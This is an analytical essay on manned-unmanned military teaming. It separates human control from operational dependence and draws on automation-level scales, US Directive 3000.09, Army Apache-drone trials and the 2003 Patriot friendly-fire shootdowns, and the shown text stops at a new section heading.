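# Manned-unmanned teaming and the shift of control and operational centrality toward machines

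## Who decides, and what the operation depends on

Manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), called "crewed-uncrewed teaming" in newer documents, means operating crewed and uncrewed systems together on one mission. For example, a helicopter crew might watch video from a drone flying ahead of it, or a fighter pilot might send an uncrewed jet to search an area of sky. This appeals to armed forces because a machine can stay out longer than a crew and go where commanders would rather not send one.

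Discussions of manned-unmanned teams often conflate control with dependence. Control is about who sets the machine's goals, chooses its actions or stops it. Dependence is about which part of the team the operation could not do without, and whose needs planners fit everything else around. A general with complete authority over an army must still plan around its fuel trucks if the army cannot move without them.

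Some of the first experiments date from the Second World War. In 1944 the US Army Air Forces packed worn-out bombers with explosives. A crew took off in each one and parachuted out, and a second aircraft then steered it by radio. In the Pacific, the US Navy used a purpose-built assault drone, the TDR-1, to destroy a Japanese anti-aircraft battery on Bougainville on 27 September 1944. *Your Grandfather's Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Macak and Jensen, 2017) reports that the Navy had ordered 1,000 of these drones and 162 crewed aircraft to direct them, but sent out only 50 drones in July 1944. In the strikes of September and October, 29 of 46 drones hit their targets while crews steered them from six to eight miles away. The Navy cancelled the project a month after the first strike. Uncrewed aircraft flew again in Vietnam, but Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the software advances of the mid-1990s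 and the spread of satellite guidance with making drones such as the Predator reliable enough for routine use. In the 2000s the US Army began sending drone video into the cockpits of its attack helicopters, and later let some crews steer the drones themselves. It grades this arrangement on a five-step scale of "levels of interoperability".

### Describing control

Control means the power to set a system's goals, choose its actions, or stop it in time to matter. For example, a crew whose stop button takes ten seconds to work has no control over a missile that arrives in five. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that a person who lacks the time or information to decide has been given an impossible task and may be blamed for a fault in the design.

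People most often describe human control of a machine in terms of a loop. With a human *in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, it acts unless a person intervenes. With the human *out of the loop*, it acts and nobody can intervene in time. These terms describe control over a single act, but people tend to apply them to whole weapons. A pilot who picks out a tank and launches a homing missile at it is in the loop when choosing the target, but may have no way to call the missile back once it is steering itself.

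*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It set out a finer scale, with ten levels of automation that differ in how a person and a computer divide a decision.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, until the person hands over a finished decision to carry out | The whole of the choice |
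| 2 | Works out the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Works out the options and recommends one | Choosing, with or without the recommendation |
| 4 | Selects one action | Doing it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out on approval | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Selects an action, gives notice, then acts | Stopping it before it happens |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Reading the report |
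| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its program judges that the person should know | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Determines whether to act at all, and whether to report | Nothing |

A person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop from level 7. Most military argument is about level 6, and its wording has changed. The 1978 list gives the person ample time to stop the action, while the version that Sheridan and two co-authors published in 2000 restricts the time for a veto, so level 6 can mean two very different jobs for the person.

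The undersea engineers were most interested in supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while a machine works out and carries out the steps. To have a mechanical arm take a nut off a bolt, for example, the operator records the grip, the half-turn and the outward pull. The computer then repeats them, checking the force on the arm after each pull. Strong resistance means that the nut is still on, so the computer turns it again. The operator watches and can take over with the control stick at any moment. Mary Cummings, a professor of engineering, described a small drone experiment along these lines in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the record of a workshop. Supervisory control helped under normal conditions. In a simulated accident it could slow the operators down, though it still did no worse than manual flying. Researchers had by then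 worried about the human side of supervisory control for decades. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators are responsible for a whole system but have almost nothing to do while it runs normally.

A single number also doesn't show which parts of the work the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A surveillance drone might scan a road by itself and mark every vehicle it detects, but leave the choice of target and the shot to a soldier. Its automation is high for acquiring and analysing information but low for deciding and acting. It is true but incomplete to say that the human decides,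 because the soldier is choosing from what the machine has found and labelled. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply reduce their work.

### Why the Defense Science Board gave up on levels

Numbered scales encourage people to design systems to reach a particular level. Cummings told the same workshop that if her engineering students are told that a level five exists, they will set out to design a level-five system, even though one mission contains several levels, depending on the task and the phase of flight. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense on science, had reached a similar view six years earlier. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and advised the department to abandon the idea.

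The board objected that the scales drew designers' attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that they implied that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that a class of vehicle can operate at one step for an entire mission. In practice, a drone may hold its course with no help while its operator aims the camera by hand and a commander approves each shot, so it operates at several levels at once. The board also found that programmes that used the levels as a development roadmap produced machines with particular functions but little resilience to unexpected events.

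The board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers write down what the human and the computer each do in every function, then examine that division of labour by rank, by phase and by its trade-offs elsewhere in the system. Rank matters because the person steering a vehicle, the section leader replanning the mission and the commander weighing contingencies each need different help. Phase matters because a division that is sensible in transit may be a bad one under attack. The trade-offs matter because software that finds the best answer in familiar situations, for example, tends to be brittle in unfamiliar ones.

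These criticisms are persuasive as advice to people who buy and build weapons, but they are weaker as objections to using the ten levels to describe one function at one moment, and the levels remain useful for that. Parasuraman and colleagues had already answered part of the objection by distinguishing four functions, though they leave open how the division of control changes with rank and phase. The Defense Science Board relies too heavily on the reassurance that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". This is true if supervision includes having launched the system, but it reveals little about whether anybody can still stop it.

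Rank and phase matter because control in an army is never held by one person. van Diggelen and colleagues separate *prior* control, which people exercise before a dilemma arises, from *real-time* control, which they exercise as it unfolds. Planners who draw the boundaries of a search area in the morning have time to think but cannot know what will be in it by the afternoon, while an operator watching at the time knows more but has less time. Some cases fall between the two. A guided torpedo carries out a choice someone made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship is harder to categorise, and an uncrewed vessel tasked with neutralising whatever it classifies as a threat is harder still.

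According to the same account, militaries still have three reasons to push decisions towards the machine. Terrain or enemy jamming may cut the radio link. Events may move too fast for a remote operator, as with hypersonic missiles. There may also be too many machines to give each one a pilot.

### The categories of Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) bases its definitions on one act, the selection of targets, instead of using scales. US policy changed again in 2026, but the 2023 definitions remain the usual reference.

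- A **semi-autonomous** weapon system, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and home in, so long as the operator keeps the choice of what to engage.
- An **autonomous** weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
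- An **operator-supervised** autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design gives operators the ability to step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions.

These categories match the loop terms less closely than they appear to. Operator-supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon, not a category between semi-autonomous and autonomous. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target, even though nobody may be able to recall them. Under the glossary's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A munition ordered to attack any tank of a given model that it comes across is therefore selecting its own targets.

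The most often quoted sentence requires designers of both kinds of system to leave room for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". The sentence does not require a person to approve each shot, and because it covers commanders as well as operators, the judgment can be made during planning, well before any target appears. This flexibility has a purpose, since shooting down a rocket and attacking a house call for different amounts of human involvement, but it also means that the phrase cannot settle a dispute about any particular weapon.

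The directive adds a review procedure in which three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and three must approve them before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones by engaging materiel (equipment, not people). For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption covers defense against attacks too sudden or too numerous for slower methods. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

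Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, treats the new text as its first major update in his commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Critics thought the update left the main problem unaddressed. Human Rights Watch (2023), writing with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, asked the United States to limit the waivers and to work for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. It also noted that the new definition drops the word "human" from "human operator". This change matters less than it might seem to, because the Department of Defense defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

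### Operational centrality

These terms describe who makes decisions but don't measure how much an operation depends on the machine. The same is true of "centaur" and "minotaur", which some writers use for teams led by humans and teams directed by machines. *Operational centrality* is the degree to which an operation depends on one element of a team and is arranged around that element's needs and limits. The term is descriptive rather than doctrinal; the glossary of Directive 3000.09, for example, has no entry for it or for manned-unmanned teaming. Because there is no official measure, this section uses three working tests.

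1. **Loss.** What stops if the element is gone? The test should apply to the kind of element and not to a single specimen, because a unit with forty spare drones hardly notices the loss of one and may be helpless without any.
2. **Limits.** Whose range, endurance, speed or need for rest sets the plan and the pace?
3. **Output.** Which element produces most of the result, whether the result is targets found, targets hit or ground watched?

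No single test is enough. The loss test alone would make fuel and radios central to almost everything, while the output test alone would miss a command aircraft that never fires but that everyone else needs in order to fire. The case for calling an element central is strong when all three tests identify it, and any disagreement between them is also informative.

The Navy's drones of 1944 show how the tests work and that the answer depends on which operation is meant. In a single strike, only the TDR-1 hit the target, so there was no strike without it. The control aircraft was just as necessary, because the drone needed someone to steer it. Neither mattered much to the Pacific campaign as a whole, which continued after the Navy cancelled the project. Macak and Jensen note that crewed aircraft had already helped to give the United States the momentum there, and that the theatre commander and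 his staff did not fully appreciate what a stand-off drone could offer.

### One patrol, three arrangements

The difference between who decides and what the operation depends on is easier to see in a hypothetical case than in historical ones. A drone and a helicopter with a crew of two patrol sixty kilometres of road, looking for vehicles that lay mines. The helicopter can stay up for two and a half hours, the drone for twelve.

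In the *scout* arrangement, the crew steers an unarmed drone a few kilometres ahead, studies its video, chooses any targets and fires the helicopter's own missiles. The patrol lasts as long as the helicopter's fuel. If the drone crashes, the crew continues with the helicopter's sensors, more slowly and at greater risk.

In the *hunter* arrangement, the drone is armed. It flies the length of the road for ten hours, finds vehicles and proposes targets, but fires only when the crew approves. The patrol ends if the drone crashes. The helicopter waits behind a ridge to relay the radio link, and a second and third helicopter take over in turn as fuel runs low.

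In the *bodyguard* arrangement, the helicopter searches and shoots, as in the scout arrangement, while the drone flies beside it to protect it. When a missile is fired from the ground, the drone's software selects it as a target and launches an interceptor without the crew's approval. The crew has two seconds to cancel the launch. If the drone crashes, the crew can still finish the patrol, though it may choose to turn back.

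| | Scout | Hunter | Bodyguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what the team fires at | Crew | Crew | Crew for vehicles, software for incoming missiles |
| What stops if the drone is lost | Little | The patrol | Little, at higher risk |
| Whose limits set the plan | Helicopter | Drone | Helicopter |
| What finds and hits most vehicles | Helicopter, with the drone's help in finding | Drone | Helicopter |

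When the drone acts as a hunter instead of a scout, the crew still decides each shot, but the operation depends mainly on the drone rather than the helicopter. A bodyguard drone leaves the helicopter central, as a scout does, but its software makes one kind of firing decision. Only this second change would affect the drone's classification under Directive 3000.09. The hunter is semi-autonomous because the crew selects every target. The bodyguard is autonomous, and whether it also counts as operator-supervised depends on whether two seconds is long enough for a busy crew to notice a mistake and cancel.

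Control and centrality can move separately, but they may not always do so. The hunter's crew formally holds a level-5 veto, but it sits behind a ridge and relies on the drone for everything it knows about a vehicle on the road. Of the four functions, the machine has taken over acquiring and analysing, and a crew that cannot check the picture has little basis for refusing. Moving the helicopter forward would give the crew its own view, but it would also expose the crew to fire and again limit the watch on the road to the helicopter's two and a half hours of fuel.

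## Army helicopters and their drones

The US Army spent about two decades trying to make something like the scout arrangement work with real aircraft. Its helicopter was the AH-64 Apache, in which a pilot flies from the rear seat and a copilot-gunner in the front seat runs the sensors and weapons. Its drones were mainly the RQ-7 Shadow, a small unarmed aircraft that worked for brigades, and the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, which was larger, worked for divisions and could carry four Hellfire missiles. Soldiers on the ground flew both. The Gray Eagle could fly for up to 25 hours, according to the U.S. Army (2014). The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, reported that a team of Apaches had up to two hours over the area where it was working (*Lot 4 AH-64E Apache Attack Helicopter Follow-on Operational Test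 and Evaluation Report*, 2014).

In a 2001 research trial, an Apache crew steered a Hunter drone and its cameras for 76 minutes, according to *Manned-Unmanned Teaming of Aircraft* (McLaughlin, 2013), a survey for Canada's defence research agency. Combat use followed in Iraq in 2006, when an aviation brigade paired Apaches with Task Force ODIN, which used drones to find roadside bombs and wanted people. In an interview cited in *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026), the brigade's commander credited the pairing with raising mission success by as much as 15 percent, counting a mission as a success if it killed the enemy without American casualties. His estimate concerns his own unit, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it helps to explain why the officers involved expected so much from the idea.

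### What each level gives the cockpit

The Army's five levels of interoperability come from STANAG 4586, a NATO standardisation agreement. NATO wrote it for ground control stations, and people who work on helicopters borrowed it. The middle column below follows McLaughlin's summary of the standard, and the right-hand column lists what is left over.

| Level | What passes to the cockpit | What stays with the ground station |
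|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drone's video or other data, relayed through somebody else | Camera, flight path, launch and landing |
| 2 | The same data, straight from the drone | Camera, flight path, launch and landing |
| 3 | Control of the payload, such as the camera and laser | Flight path, launch and landing |
| 4 | Control of the flight path as well | Launch and landing |
| 5 | Launch and landing as well | Nothing |

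Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, the NATO levels measure how far control moves from one person to another, and a higher level need not give the machine any more decisions. In practice, level 4 did rely on automation, with the crew supervising the drone from the helicopter, because a gunner in a moving helicopter has no time to fly a second aircraft by hand. In *Apache-UAV teaming combines 'best capabilities of man, machine'*, Vergun (2014) reported how Lt. Col. Ed Vedder, whose battalion was the first to demonstrate the newest Apache with the Gray Eagle, described the procedure. The pilot draws waypoints, asks for level 4 and sends the drone along the route. When the drone reaches a checkpoint, its camera turns to the map square the pilot has chosen.

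The ground operator also keeps more control than the table suggests. According to Vergun, the operator always has all five levels, even when the Apache crew is using one of them.

Control of the drone's weapons is harder to place on the scale. NATO's wording for level 3 mentions only the payload. In Vergun's account, level 3 lets the Apache pilot fire the drone's missile, but five months later the Army's engineers still described that as a future capability. In 2017 Grant Taylor, an Army research psychologist, told Army Times that weapons came with level 4. Because the level number alone doesn't establish who can fire a particular drone's missile, this has to be checked for each drone and year.

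The older AH-64D could only receive video from a drone (level 2). Van Riper (2014), in *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability*, credited the newer AH-64E with levels 3 and 4 at ranges beyond 50 kilometres. Neither model could launch or land a drone. Airbus reached level 5 in 2018, in tests in Austria with an H145 helicopter and a small uncrewed one, but European Security & Defence noted that a third person on board controlled the drone. A two-seat attack helicopter has no room for a third crew member.

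### From request to missile

The sequence below combines Vergun's description with the Army's and DOT&E's accounts of the equipment. In it, an Apache waits behind a ridge while a Gray Eagle circles ahead.

1. A soldier in a ground station flies the drone and points its camera. The Apache crew watches the video, sometimes from before take-off. The ground operator has control of the drone, and the crew can only ask for a different view.
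2. The gunner notices something and asks for level 3, or for level 4 if the drone needs to move. The ground operator decides whether to grant it.
3. The gunner now steers the camera and, at level 4, the route. The ground operator keeps watching and keeps all five levels. The Army's engineers called this "supervised control".
4. The crew identifies a target and decides whether to attack it. If friendly troops are nearby, the crew can send them the video, and they confirm the target and clear the shot. Authority over the shot lies with the crew and the ground commander it is supporting.
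5. The gunner points the drone's laser at the target, and the crew launches a Hellfire over the ridge. The missile homes in on the reflected laser light. Whoever holds the laser can therefore still influence the missile after launch, since moving the spot may pull it off the target.
6. The gunner hands the drone back. The ground operator takes over the camera and the route again, and later lands the aircraft.

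People choose the target and fire the missile, so the whole sequence is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. Authority is still split, because the gunner decides whether to fire but needs the ground operator's permission to use the drone.

Crews often skipped the middle of this sequence. Vedder said that they normally took control only briefly, and that the ground operators did so well that pilots usually let them carry on. Another pilot at the same conference preferred to leave control with the operators because they knew the mission and were "not chasing every shiny object". Many crews therefore seldom used level 4, although they were glad to have the option.

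### Trials in the desert and the laboratory

The first big operational test of the AH-64E took place in California in March and April 2012. Five new Apaches and five older ones flew 28 missions against a live opposing force, and a single Gray Eagle drone supported some of the missions. DOT&E concluded that when the new Apaches had useful drone video, their crews found targets and fired from further away than crews in the older helicopters, and succeeded more often. This compares a new helicopter with a drone to an old helicopter, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the drone. Crews could reliably receive the video but had some difficulty getting and keeping control of the Gray Eagle's camera. DOT&E asked the Army to find out why the link kept dropping.

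In 2014 the Army spent two months testing control of a Shadow drone from the Apache cockpit, at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama and at El Mirage in California. Engineers began with both aircraft on the ground, then repeated the tests with both in the air. The ground station passed control to the Apache, whose crew tried out the drone and its sensors at different speeds, heights, directions and routes. It was the first time an Apache crew had controlled a Shadow's payload and flight. The Army declared the tests a success, and its engineers mentioned "several anomalies" that they had worked through. The 2001 crew had already done much the same with a Hunter, so the main advance in 2014 was getting it to work with equipment the Army was about to issue.

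Ordinary units found teaming harder. In 2019, DOT&E assessed two later versions of the AH-64E in realistic missions and called the effectiveness of teaming "limited" for both. Sharing video between Apaches, drones and ground stations required several organisations to agree on exact technical details before each mission, and the cockpit controls, procedures and manuals were all immature. The newest version had an expanded link meant to give crews more control, but testers could not demonstrate the improvement in operational conditions. When the link did connect, it worked no better than the one on older Apaches. Two years earlier, Taylor had told Army Times that connecting to a drone was so slow and difficult that operators who had connected to one tended to stick with it.

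The most ambitious trial, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, teamed an Apache with two drones, a Shadow and a Gray Eagle. AIAA's *US Army Performed Crewed, Uncrewed Teaming Tests with AH-64 Apache, Two UAVs* (2021) dates it to October 2020 and reports that the radios on all three aircraft first needed software changes. The Apache pilot took level 3 control of the Shadow's payload and used its laser to mark a target. The Gray Eagle then fired a Hellfire, which hit the target more than 15,000 feet below. A few days later the three aircraft repeated the strike with a small glide bomb. The U.S. Army called the first shot a historic milestone, and it was impressive engineering. But nobody was jamming the links or shooting back, and manufacturers' specialists were on hand. The Army's favorable results for teaming came mainly from events like this one, and its unfavorable results from tests in which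 regular crews had to set up the links themselves.

### How much a crew can manage

Even with a perfect link, it would still be unclear whether two people can fight from a helicopter and run a drone as well. *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009) describes a test in which ten Apache pilots flew ten escort missions in an Army simulator in the summer of 2007. The pilots had two days of training and could use the drone at levels 2, 3 and 4. After the missions, they rated their workload by how much spare capacity they felt they had, using the Bedford scale, which runs from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (so high that the pilot abandons the task). The Army required a rating of no more than 6 and wanted no more than 5. Two experienced Apache pilots observed each mission and gave their own ratings.

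| Average Bedford rating | Gunner | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's own rating, with the drone | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Crew's estimate for a similar mission without it | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Observers' rating, with the drone | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The gunners thought the drone made their work slightly easier. It was one more thing to manage, but its view from above helped them find targets faster and gave them more time to attack. They rated level 4 control at 3. The observers, who could see every vehicle on the battlefield and every mistake, rated the gunners only a tenth of a point below the Army's preferred limit. Durbin and Hicks write that observers usually give higher ratings than pilots, and suspect this is because observers know more about what the pilots have missed.

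The crews' behavior fits the observers' ratings better than the crews' own. Gunners sometimes ignored radio calls or let the helicopter's own sight drift until it hit its stops. Some asked for level 4 but were too busy to take it. Several times a crew flew close to or right over its targets, or fired missiles outside the permitted limits, apparently because it had lost track of where the two aircraft were relative to the enemy. Still, the observers rated all ten missions successful.

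The study also tracked the gunners' eyes. When they had a drone, they spent 49 percent of the time looking at the screen with its video and 14 percent looking at the display for the helicopter's own sight. In the single comparison mission without a drone, the gunner looked at that display 78 percent of the time. Gunners rarely looked out of the window in either case (6 percent with the drone, 2 percent without), so the drone's video mostly replaced the picture from the helicopter's sight, not the view outside. One mission is too few to give an exact figure for flying without a drone, but the difference is very large.

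The results suggest that a rested crew can handle level 4 in daylight, in a simulator, with a ground operator ready to take the drone back, but they are much weaker evidence about a tired crew under fire. In later Army simulations, one operator supervised up to three drones, and the U.S. Army's *Unmanned aerial system improves situational awareness and mission performance* reported that this added no workload.

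### Replacing the Kiowa

While this work went on, the Army retired its light armed scout helicopter, the OH-58D Kiowa Warrior, under the Aviation Restructure Initiative of the mid-2010s. As part of the same initiative, it formed new air cavalry squadrons that combined Apaches and Shadows under one commander. Shephard's *Shadows and Apaches team for Iraq ops* names the first of ten planned squadrons as the 3rd Squadron of the 6th Cavalry Regiment. Army officials told the magazine that the squadron's Shadows had made a "significant impact" on their first tour of Iraq.

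The Kiowa's weakness was part of the case for the change. One of its pilots told the 2014 conference that crews had been "successful despite the platform", and that the enemy had let them get close. An enemy with better air defences might not let them. A drone could get close without risking a crew, while the Apache stayed behind a hill with heavier weapons. Money was also a factor. Col. Thomas von Eschenbach, who managed drone requirements for the Army and had flown Kiowas, said retiring aircraft had freed the funds to move drones out of military intelligence and into combat brigades.

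Von Eschenbach also insisted that Apaches, not Shadows, were replacing the Kiowa. Apaches were taking the Kiowa's place on the flight line, but the claim is misleading about which aircraft would do the scouting. An Army engineer summed up the 2014 trials as "Shadow is the scout. Apache is the killer." If the Shadow failed as a scout, the squadron would have to scout with a heavy attack helicopter or do without.

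Pairing Apaches with Shadow drones often failed, according to Steckler, who joined one of the new squadrons as an aviation officer in 2016. Apache crews trained to launch at a moment's notice, and the Shadow took too long to get airborne. It couldn't fly in winds that Apaches routinely flew in. It needed a proper runway, which soldiers had to build if there wasn't one, and it was so loud that people compared it to a flying lawnmower, a serious fault in a scout. Badly placed antennas made the cockpit link unreliable, and Apache crews, who were already busy, lost interest.

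### Was the drone only ever a helper?

Steckler puts much of the blame on Army aviation's culture. Its leaders were pilots who, in his view, could imagine drones only as accessories to the helicopters they knew. Officers with flight training led the Apache platoons, while enlisted soldiers with less training, lower pay and more chores flew the Shadows. The two groups trained at opposite ends of the country. When a Shadow crashed, the unit had to investigate almost as if it had lost a helicopter, so nobody wanted to learn by taking risks with it. Officers who reported problems were told they weren't trying hard enough. The commander who had led the brigade in Iraq told Steckler that he had passed his lessons on to Army leaders, but that "vested interests in maintaining the status quo" got in the way.

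The Army had reasons for keeping helicopter crews in charge. Its engineers presented the drone as an extra source of information that kept the crew out of danger. The Shadow was familiar, already in service and cheaper than an armed Gray Eagle. Vedder did not expect drones to replace crewed aircraft soon, and Army aviation's leaders have largely kept that view. In October 2025 Maj. Gen. Clair Gill, who commands the Army's aviation centre, warned against taking the lessons of Ukraine too far. His crews can hide in darkness, terrain and bad weather, and he expected the present aircraft to stay in service "for a long time".

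Steckler's explanation is convincing about the choice of drone and the treatment of its crews, but less so about why the teams performed badly once they existed. Paying operators better would not have shortened the runway the Shadow needed or quietened its engine, and DOT&E's complaints in 2019 were about interfaces, procedures and links that gave trouble with drones in general. An Army that thought of drones as a new kind of combat power might well have bought a better one or fixed the link sooner. But making squadrons depend on the Shadow as it was would have been reckless, and the crews who kept it in a supporting role were probably right. The strongest evidence for Steckler's explanation is Task Force ODIN, which got good results from an even older Shadow, though it used the Shadow sparingly, alongside armed drones, and its soldiers modified the aircraft as they went.

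### After the Shadow

The Army stopped trying to team Apaches with Shadows in 2025. It has retired the Shadow and disbanded the air cavalry squadrons, and according to Steckler it plans to cut 6,500 aviation positions over two years. The Army Transformation Initiative, which the Army secretary and chief of staff announced in May 2025, also called for the service to stop buying Gray Eagles and the older AH-64D. The Army is keeping the AH-64E, the model that can steer a drone, and in 2019 it planned to fly Apaches until 2050.

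Some of the Shadow's work may pass to small drones that a helicopter carries and releases in flight. The Army calls them "launched effects" and released one from a Black Hawk in a test in Arizona in 2020. These drones need no runway and arrive with the helicopter, which addresses two of the Shadow's worst faults. They also depend more on the helicopter, since they can only start work where it has taken them.

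The rules for passing control of drones have remained in use longer than the aircraft they were written for. In July 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) described two sets of interoperability profiles, the technical standards that let one manufacturer's drone work with another's control station. Block I covers the fleet of roughly 2006 to 2024. Block III covers current and future drones and adds autonomous and cooperative behaviour. Both build on STANAG 4586, but Block III has a more robust handover process, so control no longer has to pass between one station and one aircraft at a time.

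### Where the centre was

Control of the drone moved from the ground station towards the cockpit, but it stayed with humans throughout. The operation's dependence on the drone barely changed. The clearest evidence is that some squadrons chose to deploy to the Middle East without their Shadow drones. The squadrons relied on the Apache to do the killing, and it could still find targets with its own sight and radar when it had no Shadow.

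The test of limits gives a less clear result. In 2021 Steckler's squadron became the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the Army's highest level of aerial gunnery, and the Army named it its top aviation battalion. The squadron had to arrange the training around what the Shadow, the less capable aircraft, could do, because the Army wanted the pairing to work. So for a while the drone's limits determined the plan, even though the squadron could have fought without it.

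The Gray Eagle came closer to a central role on a few occasions. According to Van Riper, during the AH-64E's testing in 2013, one found a target and sent video of it to an Apache more than 100 kilometres away, whose crew directed the artillery that destroyed it without leaving their assembly area. The crew made the decisions, but they could have done so outside the helicopter with a screen and a radio.

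## Patriot air defence and the human veto

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Unlike Apache crews, who chose their own targets and usually had time for a second look, Patriot operators judge targets that a computer has already identified, and may have a minute or less to reject the identification. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, although people had the authority to stop the shot both times.

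### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits. When the radar picks up an object, the computer compares its flight path and other characteristics with programmed profiles. The system also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which the transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A missing reply counts against the object, though the transponder may simply be broken. MIT Technology Review explains that the computer's conclusions appear as icons on a screen, so the operator never sees the object itself.

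The crew then adds what it knows from other sources, such as whether friendly jets are due back, and applies the rules of engagement. The next step depends on the mode. The table is based on *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
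| Detecting and classifying | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
| Judging whether the target is valid | Crew | Crew, if it has time |
| Launching | Only after an operator authorises it | Unless an operator halts it |
| After launch | An operator can abort the missile | An operator can abort the missile |

Semi-automatic mode corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and automatic mode to level 6.

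Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and commanders facing a nuclear war would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, where the traffic is heavier and harder to identify. Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's software was too brittle to handle this traffic. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

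This changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched Patriot to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to control each one. How many Scuds they hit is disputed, but Hawley recalls that the Army came home very pleased with Patriot and began to rely on the automatic mode. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

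### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what a nearby Patriot crew saw. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming directly towards the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and the rules allowed it to fire in self-defence. It fired, and the Patriot missile killed both airmen in the Tornado instantly.

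The British board of inquiry found many contributory causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that didn't trigger a warning in the cockpit. The battery could query the encrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. It covered the many models available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other air traffic.

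The board also criticised training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting would have seemed reckless because they thought a missile was about to hit them.

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and prominent critic of Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was no reason ever to fire at an airplane. He was probably right, but the Tornado's attackers didn't think they were firing at an airplane, and a ban on shooting at aircraft offers little protection to one that the software has labelled as a missile.

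### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later a US Air Force F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Nobody was hurt. The error shows that people in that campaign also misidentified friendly forces, though it had nothing to do with Patriot's firing modes.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders let units keep Patriot in automatic mode but required them to put their launchers on standby, so that nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to give commanders a second look at each target.

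On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who oversaw engagements from battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. When the interceptor switched on its seeker, it found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

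The standby rule had in effect replaced a veto with a requirement for approval, since the battery could no longer fire unless someone acted. This should have been safer, but people gave approval with the same action they used to get ready.

An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight and believes the launch crew never knew for certain that it had hit an F/A-18. He is convincing about the order to ready the launchers, which a person under pressure could easily have given by mistake. It's harder to tell whether he is right about the seconds after the launch, because he doesn't give the evidence the board relied on.

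### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

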